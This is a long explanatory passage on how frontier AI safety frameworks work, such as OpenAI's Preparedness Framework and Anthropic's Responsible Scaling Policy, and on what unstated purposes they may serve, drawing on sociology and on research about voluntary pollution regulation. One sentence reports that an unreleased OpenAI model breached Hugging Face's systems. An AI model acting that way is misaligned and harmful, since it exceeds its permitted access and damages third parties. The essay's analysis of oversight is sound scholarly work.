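# The unstated organizational functions of frontier AI safety frameworks

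## What are frontier AI safety frameworks, and what do companies say they are for?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most advanced ("frontier") AI models explains how it will test them for dangerous abilities, and what protections it will have in place before it releases a model with those abilities or trains it further. The frameworks address very large harms. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a Frontier Safety Framework.

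Most frameworks center on a conditional promise, or if-then commitment. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the company will put certain safeguards in place and hold the model back until it has done so.

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and they say the main purpose is to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The frameworks may also help companies reassure governments, keep a worried staff together, send messages to rivals or justify a release. Companies have acknowledged some of these uses, though not always in the frameworks.

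### The parts of a framework

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023 and has compared them since. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025 and divides their contents into nine parts.

| Part | What the company sets out | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
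|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk without new protections | 9 |
| Security of model weights | Measures against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limits on access and on the model's behaviour, to prevent misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
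| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies promise some oversight and some process for revising their frameworks. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, and a less thorough test can place a dangerous model below the threshold. By METR's count, three of the companies (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) have no capability thresholds, so their frameworks lack the "if" of an if-then commitment. METR counted whether each part was present, not how demanding it was.

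### One threshold, from test to decision

Help with biological weapons is among the most common dangers in the frameworks, and OpenAI's treatment of it shows how the parts fit together. The company starts from a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could come about, and derives two thresholds from it. A model reaches the lower threshold, "High", if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel threat without human involvement.

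Companies then test a model by asking it biology questions and comparing its answers with those of experts. They also run uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model improves people's performance on a task. According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet using uplift trials for novices, tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions.

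OpenAI attaches requirements to each threshold. A model at High must have security controls against theft, and it must also have safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be, which it had not done when it published the text.

People at the company then decide whether to go ahead and with what safeguards. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board and a separate body of trustees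 normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required when the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

In practice, the evidence has tended to fall short of showing that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI found that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully. When it later launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user, OpenAI treated the system as High and activated the safeguards, while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It made the same choice for the reasoning model in GPT-5. In both cases, OpenAI activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule the danger out. That trigger is more cautious than the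 wording of the threshold requires, and it leaves much to the judgment of whoever interprets the results.

The wording of these thresholds varies by company. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Magic, a small coding-model company, asks whether a non-expert could synthesize a viable pandemic agent. A single model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not another.

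### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) credited the general idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group now called METR, which had also advised on the text. Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions for more capable models. It acknowledged at the time that the analogy was weak in one respect, since the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems nobody had built. The company therefore defined only the nearest levels and promised to define each later one before it was needed. It also promised to pause whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to make them safe, a commitment it dropped in February 2026.

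OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such protocols. Four more have signed since. As of December 2025, METR listed twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published one.

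California and the European Union now require the largest developers to produce documents of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have written documents separate from their existing frameworks to comply with these requirements. When OpenAI published its compliance document in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The voluntary frameworks change often. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, the fifth version in under five months. Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 when METR made its comparison. OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of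 cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new situation called for a broader approach than its current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In September OpenAI was still assessing Astra against the version 2 thresholds. At the end of that month, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

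### The aims the companies state

OpenAI describes its framework as its way of "tracking and preparing for" new abilities in the most advanced models that could lead to severe harm. In August 2026, it said it had written the framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning what to do as new abilities emerged. Google DeepMind builds its framework around the levels of ability at which its models, without protective measures, "may pose heightened risk of severe harm".

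Anthropic's stated purpose for its policy has changed over time. In 2023 the company offered "a concrete framework for managing these risks" and sought to establish "clear expectations and accountability". The second generation of the policy was firmer. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In the 2026 text, Anthropic aims to make sure that, from the perspective of the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A model too dangerous to pass the 2025 test could pass the 2026 one if it were useful enough. Anthropic's reason for the change is that the total risk depends on what every developer does, so a company that stopped alone might only hand the lead to less careful ones.

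The stated aims also go beyond reducing risk. OpenAI lists four activities in its introduction. The first three are choosing what to track, measuring it and safeguarding against it. The fourth is "Build trust", which includes building confidence that the company is meeting its commitments. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to enable their safe use. In 2025 it said it wanted its approach to managing risk to be "exportable", which presumably means that others could adopt it. So the official texts give some support, if only in a phrase, for counting reassurance, the release of models and influence over other companies among the frameworks' aims.

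### What Anthropic hoped its policy would do

The fullest account of what a framework is for comes from a blog post that Anthropic (2026) published when it released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. In it, Anthropic explained how it had hoped the original policy would affect the company and the world (its "theory of change") and assessed how each of these hopes had turned out.

Anthropic first hoped that its policy would act as an "internal forcing function". If staff could not launch a model until certain safeguards were ready, a large and growing organization would treat those safeguards as necessary work and finish them sooner. Anthropic says this happened. To meet its own third safety level, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources, it developed classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it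 activated the full set of protections in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy, but Anthropic does identify a specific rule and the engineering work it says resulted.

The company also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would adopt similar policies and compete to be safer. The policies might also become industry standards or feed into law. Anthropic counts this as a success too, citing the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and the laws that came later. There is some support for this in OpenAI's 2025 framework, where OpenAI notes that two of its reporting procedures parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. This is good evidence of borrowing but weaker evidence of a race, since METR was promoting such frameworks independently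 and the Seoul commitments gave companies a separate reason to publish them.

A third hope was that crossing a threshold would be a distinct event that helped produce agreement about risk. Anthropic expected to impose safeguards on itself, then take its evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too. This mostly did not work. In the case of the biological threshold, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A company can add safeguards to its own model because it suspects a risk, but that suspicion is weak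 grounds for persuading competitors or legislatures to act.

Last, Anthropic had expected to need safeguards that no single company could manage, such as protection against misuse by states. It hoped that by the time models became that capable, governments would see the danger and help to coordinate a response. It now reports that government action has been slow and that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. This is slightly at odds with the credit it takes for laws in California, New York and the European Union, though its complaint is mainly about the US federal government. Anthropic also concluded that it might be unable to meet its own requirements for the higher levels alone. It cites the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". In response, Anthropic split its policy into measures that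 it plans to take whatever others do and measures that it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave none of these four hopes in the introduction to the 2023 policy. The closest it came was later in the document, where it said it planned to use future safety levels partly "to guide and focus our safety and security investments". The document set out what Anthropic promised to do about dangerous models, but included very little about the effect it wanted the promise to have on its own staff, competitors or governments. By July 2026, Anthropic had added some of these intended effects to the policy. In version 3.4, it lists "example-setting" among its means of advancing safety across the industry. It also says it hopes its published safety goals will create a forcing function, because the work they call for can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

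## How can a document serve purposes it does not state?

Anthropic hoped its policy would make its own staff finish safeguards sooner, but did not say so in the 2023 text. Sociologists have long studied such gaps between a rule's stated purpose and what it does for the people who adopt it. They disagree about why the gaps arise, and therefore about what a company is likely to do after publishing a framework.

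### Function, intention and concealment

The usual vocabulary comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *Manifest and Latent Functions* (1957), he complained that his colleagues kept confusing people's motives for a practice with its consequences, although the two "vary independently". He defined a manifest function as a consequence that helps some specified unit (a person, a group, a whole society) adapt and that the people involved intended. A latent function also helps the unit adapt, but the people involved neither intended nor recognized it.

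Merton's example was the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony does not produce rain, but Merton regarded calling it a superstition for that reason as name-calling rather than explanation. He asked what the ceremony did for the Hopi. Whether or not it rained, the ceremony brought scattered members of the group together for a common activity, which strengthened their sense of belonging to one people.

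Merton's two terms do not cover many of the cases that matter for AI frameworks. A company can intend an effect without writing it down, or come to value an effect it never aimed at. Calling a function unstated, calling it unintended and calling it concealed are three separate claims. Anyone can check the first by reading the document, but establishing the second requires knowing what the drafters were aiming at. Concealment is a much stronger charge, because it means that people at the company knew of the purpose and acted to hide it from outsiders.

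The hope that Anthropic left out of its 2023 policy was intended, by the company's own account, and the company has since published it. So it was never latent, and nothing suggests concealment. By contrast, if a company's more worried employees stay because it has a framework, and no manager foresaw this, the effect is latent until somebody notices it. Once recruiters start to mention the framework to candidates, the effect is no longer latent, though the framework itself may still not mention it. Most such omissions are innocent, for example when a hospital's hand-washing policy does not mention the hospital's insurance premiums, as is usual.

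### Rules adopted for approval

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, questioned the standard explanation for departments, plans and written procedures, which was that they coordinate complicated work efficiently. Researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and evaluated one another too vaguely to coordinate much. If formal structure often fails to coordinate work, efficiency cannot fully explain why organizations have so much of it.

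Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt some formal structures to gain legitimacy. People share beliefs about what a proper organization has, such as a safety department or a personnel office. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the arrangement works. Conforming to them brings an organization support and some protection against charges of negligence, since it would otherwise look careless. For instance, companies hire economists whose analyses perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them to show that they acted prudently.

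However, general rules fit particular work badly. Following them to the letter is inefficient, and admitting that they do not fit forfeits the approval. Organizations therefore tend to let their work depart from their official rules, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. These organizations leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. Inspection could expose the gap between rules and work, so organizations try to keep it to a minimum, and boards, accreditors and government agencies often cooperate by taking credentials at face value.

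Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence such ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society better or worse overall.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is harder to tell whether a school has educated anyone. Catastrophic risk is an extreme case, because nobody can inspect a disaster that did not happen. The theory fits the later frameworks better than the first one. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, responsible AI companies were not yet expected to have a framework, so Anthropic had no convention to conform to. But Meyer and Rowan also allowed for organizations that try to make their own procedures the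 rule for everyone, which is close to what Anthropic says it hoped for.

Another theory addresses the spread from one framework to twelve. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, first published in 1983) asks why organizations in the same field grow alike even as their leaders try to change them. Powell had seen something similar in students, according to *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, an article from Stanford's business school. Before job interviews, colourfully dressed students would go into the bathrooms and change into muted business clothes. *The iron cage revisited* identifies three processes that make organizations alike. In the coercive process, organizations respond to formal or informal pressure from those who regulate them. In the mimetic process, they copy other organizations, which is common when nobody knows what success looks like. In the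 normative process, professionals carry the same standards from one employer to the next.

AI companies have plausibly experienced all three processes. Governments secured the Seoul commitments, OpenAI drew on Meta's framework, and METR's specialists promoted the same basic design to many companies. The resemblance between the twelve documents does not show which process mattered most. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture forty years after the original, Powell (2023) explained that fierce competition that selects strongly for performance is enough to make organizations alike, and that the three processes apply where such competition is absent. AI companies compete fiercely over products, but customers can hardly reward the company that is best at preventing catastrophes, so the three processes probably apply to safety.

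A company may face contradictory demands, such as high profits, secure jobs and little pollution, that no single course of action will satisfy. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, pointed out that an organization produces talk and decisions as well as products, and can use each to satisfy a different group. He described a Swedish city that could afford only one large project. Before an election, its leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 investments and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. They then left it out of the budget, and the following year the city built a town hall.

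Brunsson called this organizational hypocrisy, but no individual has to be a hypocrite. One department can write the speeches while another makes the product, and each may be consistent. Meyer and Rowan thought the gap protects a respected rule from the messiness of the work, whereas Brunsson thought talk in one direction can make it easier to act in the other, because it satisfies the people who would otherwise object. He noted that the most extensive nationalization of Swedish industry took place under a liberal government. If he is right, a company could make its strongest statements about caution when its releases are fastest.

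### Checks and plans that reassure

In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) examined how auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment from the early 1980s. He traced this spread to political demands for accountability, but doubted that audits could provide the assurance people wanted. Auditors cannot examine everything an organization does, so they often check its control systems and records instead. This gives the organization a reason to put its effort into whatever leaves good records. An AI company, for example, can easily document that it ran a test on schedule, but it is much harder to document that the test would have caught a dangerous model.

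In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke, another American sociologist, used the term "fantasy documents" for plans to manage disasters that nobody knows how to manage. His examples included plans for recovering from nuclear war, cleaning up enormous oil spills at sea and evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident. The planners had little or no relevant experience, so they reasoned from things they did understand, such as small spills and ordinary evacuations. The finished plans presented deep uncertainty as a risk that experts had under control. The planners were not necessarily lying, and some may have believed their plans.

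Parts of the AI frameworks resemble Clarke's fantasy documents. Anthropic's analogy with biosafety levels, whose limits the company admitted, is the kind of borrowed comparison Clarke described. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a poor match, because the company openly left the safeguards for it unspecified, whereas a fantasy document would have described them in detail.

### Gaps that nobody planned

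In all of these accounts the organization is performing for an audience, but Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger* explains how conduct can diverge from rules without one. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket boosters, argued that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had been recording damage to the seals on earlier flights for years. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that NASA took each flight that survived as further evidence that the damage was acceptable. Pressure to keep to the schedule also shifted the burden of proof, until the people who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

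Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for a process in which people depart slightly from a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal. She used "structural secrecy" for the way specialization and reporting lines keep information from the people who could act on it, even when nobody is hiding anything. She offered both ideas as alternatives to the view of the manager as an "amoral calculator" who weighs the gains from breaking a rule against the risks. The managers who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

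Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process and could complete every safety procedure while drifting towards failure. They cite competition between companies and the public resignations of safety researchers. Their evidence is suggestive, but it rests largely on comparisons with three famous accidents (the other two are Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes). They acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often the same dynamics end in failure.

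A gap between policy and practice is weak evidence of what anyone intended, because from outside, this kind of drift is hard to distinguish from a deliberate gap. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the center, the gap was deliberate in some cases and emerged without a plan in others.

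A company can also follow its rules exactly and still miss their purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. The familiar kind is a gap between policy and practice, as when a company promises a test and skips it. The other is a gap between means and ends, as when the company runs the test but the test does little to reduce the danger. Bromley and Powell considered the second kind more common and more consequential. Demands for transparency push companies to do what they said they would, but this may not achieve much where cause and effect are unclear. Bromley and Powell expected organizations in that position to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals.

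Anthropic's five versions of its policy in under five months look somewhat like perpetual reform, but also like what a conscientious company would do in a field that changes every month. The number of versions is not enough to tell which it is. Research on corporate responsibility has faced a similar difficulty. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls on scholars to move from asking whether companies carry out their programmes to asking what effect the programmes have.

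### Elster's objection

Even if frameworks reassure governments, it does not follow that companies have them because governments need reassuring. The reassurance comes after the framework, so it cannot have caused the framework, and many things have useful effects that played no part in bringing them about. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster spent much of his career arguing against inferences of this kind.

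There are two ways to explain a practice by its effects. The simpler is to show that somebody foresaw the effect and acted to bring it about, which makes the explanation an ordinary one about intentions. The other is for effects that nobody intended, and Elster set demanding conditions for it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The practice must produce an effect that benefits some group. The people who carry on the practice must not have intended the benefit, and the group must not recognize where it comes from. The benefit must also keep the practice going, by a chain of causes that passes through the group. Elster complained that sociologists usually established the benefit and assumed the rest. Biologists can often rely on natural selection to meet the last condition, but he saw no general equivalent in society.

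The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that one can have good grounds for a functional explanation before knowing the mechanism. If a practice regularly appears where it would be useful and not elsewhere, that pattern is evidence for the explanation. Elster answered that some third factor could produce both the practice and the benefit. Elster's objection is the stronger one for AI frameworks, because there are only a dozen cases and most of the companies had signed the same commitments. Meyer and Rowan's suggestion that approved organizations are more likely to survive also offers little support here, because the frameworks have existed for only three years. A claim that a company has a framework because of some unstated benefit therefore needs evidence about that company.

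Five kinds of evidence would help.

The timing of a document's publication can be evidence of an unstated purpose. If a company publishes its safety framework when outside attention peaks, rather than when its models approach dangerous capabilities, it probably had an outside audience in mind. But a deadline can also make people finish work they sincerely wanted to do.

Different purposes call for different wording. An employee arguing with a manager can cite "We will not release the model until an outside laboratory has repeated the test." "We will take appropriate measures" may reassure a casual reader but constrains almost nobody. Some wording, however, is vague only because nobody knows exactly where certain thresholds should lie.

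A company's revisions to its framework show which promises it wants to keep. Loosening a threshold shortly before the company's own model would have crossed it is more revealing than loosening it after new research. Brunsson distinguished implementation, in which a decision leads to action, from legitimation, in which people who have already acted or committed to acting seek a decision to justify it. The dates of drafts and release plans can show which took place.

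Outsiders' best evidence of whether a rule constrains a company is how the company acts when the rule conflicts with its other interests. A company that delays a profitable release because its safeguards are unfinished has shown that the rule can constrain it. The rule may still serve other functions, such as improving the company's reputation through a visible sacrifice. If the rule has never required a sacrifice, outsiders cannot tell whether the company would follow it when it did.

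Insider testimony, including emails and early drafts, comes closest to showing intention, but it can be biased. Former employees may have grievances, current employees may own shares, and people tend to remember their own motives kindly. Anthropic's account of what it hoped for in 2023 is valuable, but documents from that time would be stronger evidence, because the company published its account more than two years later, while explaining why it was changing the policy.

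Showing that Elster's feedback loop is at work also requires evidence of what happens when the benefit changes. If companies let their frameworks lapse after governments stopped paying attention to them, that would be good evidence that the frameworks had persisted because they provided reassurance.

### A framework published before a summit

The Seoul commitments gave companies until the next summit, in Paris, to publish their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists a draft from xAI dated February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. A hypothetical company publishes its framework a week before such a deadline. In the framework, the company sets capability thresholds, promises to test its models every three months, and says it will delay a release if safeguards are not ready. A year later, it has a model close to one of the thresholds.

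The publication date shows that the deadline mattered, but this fits every account, including the simple one in which the company wants to reduce risk and finished the document because of the summit. The accounts differ more in their predictions about what happens afterwards.

| Account | What would probably happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The stated aim | The company hires testers, keeps to the schedule and delays the release if necessary | It drops tests once attention moves elsewhere |
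| Meyer and Rowan | The document stays online, engineers work much as before, and the company avoids close inspection | It admits inspectors who are free to publish what they find |
| DiMaggio and Powell | Later versions come to resemble the leading companies' texts, even where these suit its models badly | It departs from its peers for reasons specific to its models |
| Brunsson | Its public statements grow more cautious as its releases speed up | Its statements and its releases become more cautious together |
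| Power | It runs more of the tests that leave good records and neglects work that is hard to document | It pays for open-ended investigation with no checklist |
| Clarke | It writes detailed emergency plans and never rehearses them | It holds drills and rewrites the plans when they fail |
| Vaughan | Staff approve small exceptions one at a time, and nobody sees the total | It tracks exceptions centrally and tightens the rules as they accumulate |
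| Bromley and Powell (means–ends) | It does everything it promised but cannot show that the danger has fallen | Outside tests show that its safeguards stop the misuse they target |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and one event may fit more than one of them. If the company releases the model without a test it had promised, that is consistent with Meyer and Rowan, with Brunsson and with Vaughan. The company's testing history would help to separate them. If engineers ignored the testing schedule from the first month, the company probably never connected the document to its work, as Meyer and Rowan would expect. If the company ran the first three tests in full, shortened the fourth and skipped the fifth, with less discussion each time, Vaughan's normalization of deviance is the better explanation.

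The timing of exceptions relative to outside events would provide another clue. A company performing for an audience has reason to be most careful just before summits and hearings. Vaughan's process, by contrast, depends on internal routine and production pressure, so exceptions should accumulate whether or not anyone is watching. It would also help to know who was aware of the missing test. If the testers knew but the executives who approved the release did not, the cause may be structural secrecy. If the executives knew and said nothing in public, the gap is closer to deliberate.

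Structural secrecy and decoupling may also predict different things about how the company describes its revisions. Decoupling gives the company a reason to leave out changes that weaken its promises more often than changes that strengthen them, while structural secrecy does not. Zhu has used this difference to test the two theories on real frameworks. One could distinguish Brunsson's theory from Meyer and Rowan's by comparing what the company told ministers with what it told investors in the same month. Brunsson would expect the company to tell the two audiences different things, and its product schedule to match what it told investors.

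Suppose the company delays the release by two months and loses customers as a result. That would be strong evidence that the framework is not only for show, but the safeguards the company waited for may still not work. To find out, someone outside the company would have to try to get dangerous help from the model with and without the safeguards. If no model ever came near a threshold, the promise to delay would remain untested, and outsiders could judge the framework by little except whether the quarterly tests took place.

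## Do frameworks reassure governments and delay stricter law?

A company that publishes a framework before a summit gives governments something they asked for. Ministers and legislators may then feel less need for a law, an effect known as pre-emption of regulation. This differs from pre-emption in American law, where a federal law overrides state laws. Researchers have found evidence of the effect in environmental policy. The evidence on AI is thinner, and it suggests that frameworks have done more to shape later laws than to prevent legislation.

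### The economic argument

To get a law passed, members of the public have to learn how a problem affects them and which remedies are feasible, then find others who agree and lobby together. This is easier for companies, which are far fewer and usually know what a regulation would cost them. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) used this difference to explain why companies cut pollution that no law forbids.

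In their model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organize. If they do, both sides lobby, and the government imposes a mandatory cut on top of the voluntary one. Slightly simplified, consumers stay at home if

*U(V) ≥ U(V + M) − m − f*

where *V* is the voluntary cut, *M* is the further cut that lobbying would win, and *U* is what a given total cut is worth to a consumer after any rise in prices. Each consumer would spend *m* on lobbying and *f* on getting organized. Suppose the law would be worth $10 to each consumer and the campaign would cost each of them $12. Nobody campaigns. The cheapest way for companies to avoid a law is therefore the smallest voluntary cut that makes a campaign not worth its cost.

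This works only when organizing is neither too hard nor too easy. If it is very hard, nobody would campaign anyway, so companies have no reason to make voluntary cuts. If it is very easy, the cuts needed to prevent a campaign may cost companies more than they save. Companies that coordinate can pre-empt a law in more situations than companies acting separately.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on US releases of seventeen toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found lower releases in states with proportionally more members. They corrected for the possibility that pollution itself drives people to join such groups, but membership is still an indirect measure of how likely a law was.

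Under certain assumptions about lobbying, pre-empting a law with voluntary pollution cuts leaves both companies and consumers better off than a political fight would have. A voluntary cut raises the total reduction that consumers could win by campaigning, so if they still choose not to campaign, they must prefer what they have. However, the comparison is with the law that lobbying would have produced, which in the model is weaker than the ideal one. Voluntary cuts can leave pollution even further from the ideal level.

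The favourable result in Maxwell and colleagues' model also depends on the voluntary step being binding, for instance because a company has built it into its production technology. This assumption fits AI frameworks badly, because an AI company can revise its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. If people rely on a promise instead of organizing for stricter law, and the company later withdraws it, they lose the safeguard and still have to organize. Consumers in the model can also see how much pollution has fallen, whereas the public cannot see how much a framework has reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

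*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models regulation, self-regulation and boycotts over time, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. A delay of a year or two is more serious for AI, which changes every few months, than for plastic packaging.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. The Audubon Society, a bird-conservation group, helped the researchers study the activists.

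The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. In some versions, companies promised containers with 70% recycled content (a deep programme), and in others only 30% (a shallow one). They also varied the share of companies taking part, from half the industry to all of it.

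Modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most clearly when every company joined. In simulations that Malhotra (2019) described, the side that wanted regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 4% when the whole industry adopted a deep programme, and to 16% when it adopted a shallow one. The shallow programme therefore achieved 52 percentage points of the deep programme's 64-point reduction, presumably at much lower cost, and Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". Programmes that only half of the companies joined made little difference.

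These percentages are simulated, and the participants were responding to a brief description of a programme, without the criticism that real programmes attract. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about either plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. A control group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about the companies' voluntary efforts, and some of them then read a magazine extract accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they were.

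People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the control group did. But their support for a law to reduce use of the products was not measurably higher, and support for compulsory reporting barely changed. Respondents on the left, and those with strong environmental views, became less supportive of government action after reading about the voluntary measures, and the accusation did not raise their support above the control group's level. Kolcava could not randomize people's politics, so this pattern is only suggestive. If AI is similar, critics who expose a weak framework may hurt the company's reputation without much increasing public demand for law.

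However, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* finds in two studies that public support for legislation can rise when companies announce a change in their practices, depending on people's politics. The announcement may alert people to a problem that they had not thought needed a law. These results can be reconciled with those of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about much stricter rules, whereas the legislation in these two studies would have required what the companies had already begun to do. Voluntary action could plausibly make a strict law less likely and a law that copies the voluntary practice more likely, which is roughly what happened with AI in California.

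### Fewer inspections for volunteers

Voluntary action may also change how officials enforce existing laws. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join its 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The targets were not enforceable. The EPA said that companies that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement.

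Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, instead estimated that joining reduced inspections of a facility by a cumulative 37% by 1995. They followed 319 manufacturers and 1,257 of their facilities from 1989 to 1995. Companies seem to have anticipated fewer inspections, since those that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Companies in states with more members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, were also more likely to join, which gives some support to the pre-emption theory.

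The inspectors may have been right to relax their scrutiny. Innes and Sam attribute to the programme a cumulative fall in participants' releases equal to more than 45% of their 1990 emissions, with most of the effect in the first year. Other researchers put the reduction below 19%, or found none once they allowed for general trends over time. If the favourable estimate is right, regulators got cleaner air in return for less scrutiny. An AI regulator would find it harder to tell whether reducing scrutiny had brought a similar benefit, because it would have no equivalent of measured pollution to compare.

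These studies concern the environment, and some of the ways AI differs favour pre-emption. Few companies build the most advanced models, so they can coordinate more easily, and limited public understanding of the technology makes campaigns expensive. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals for advanced AI, ranks the Seoul commitments as one of the two lightest. With twenty signatories, they are fairly close to a broad but shallow programme, although some of the resulting frameworks are much deeper than others.

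### What companies said about AI bills

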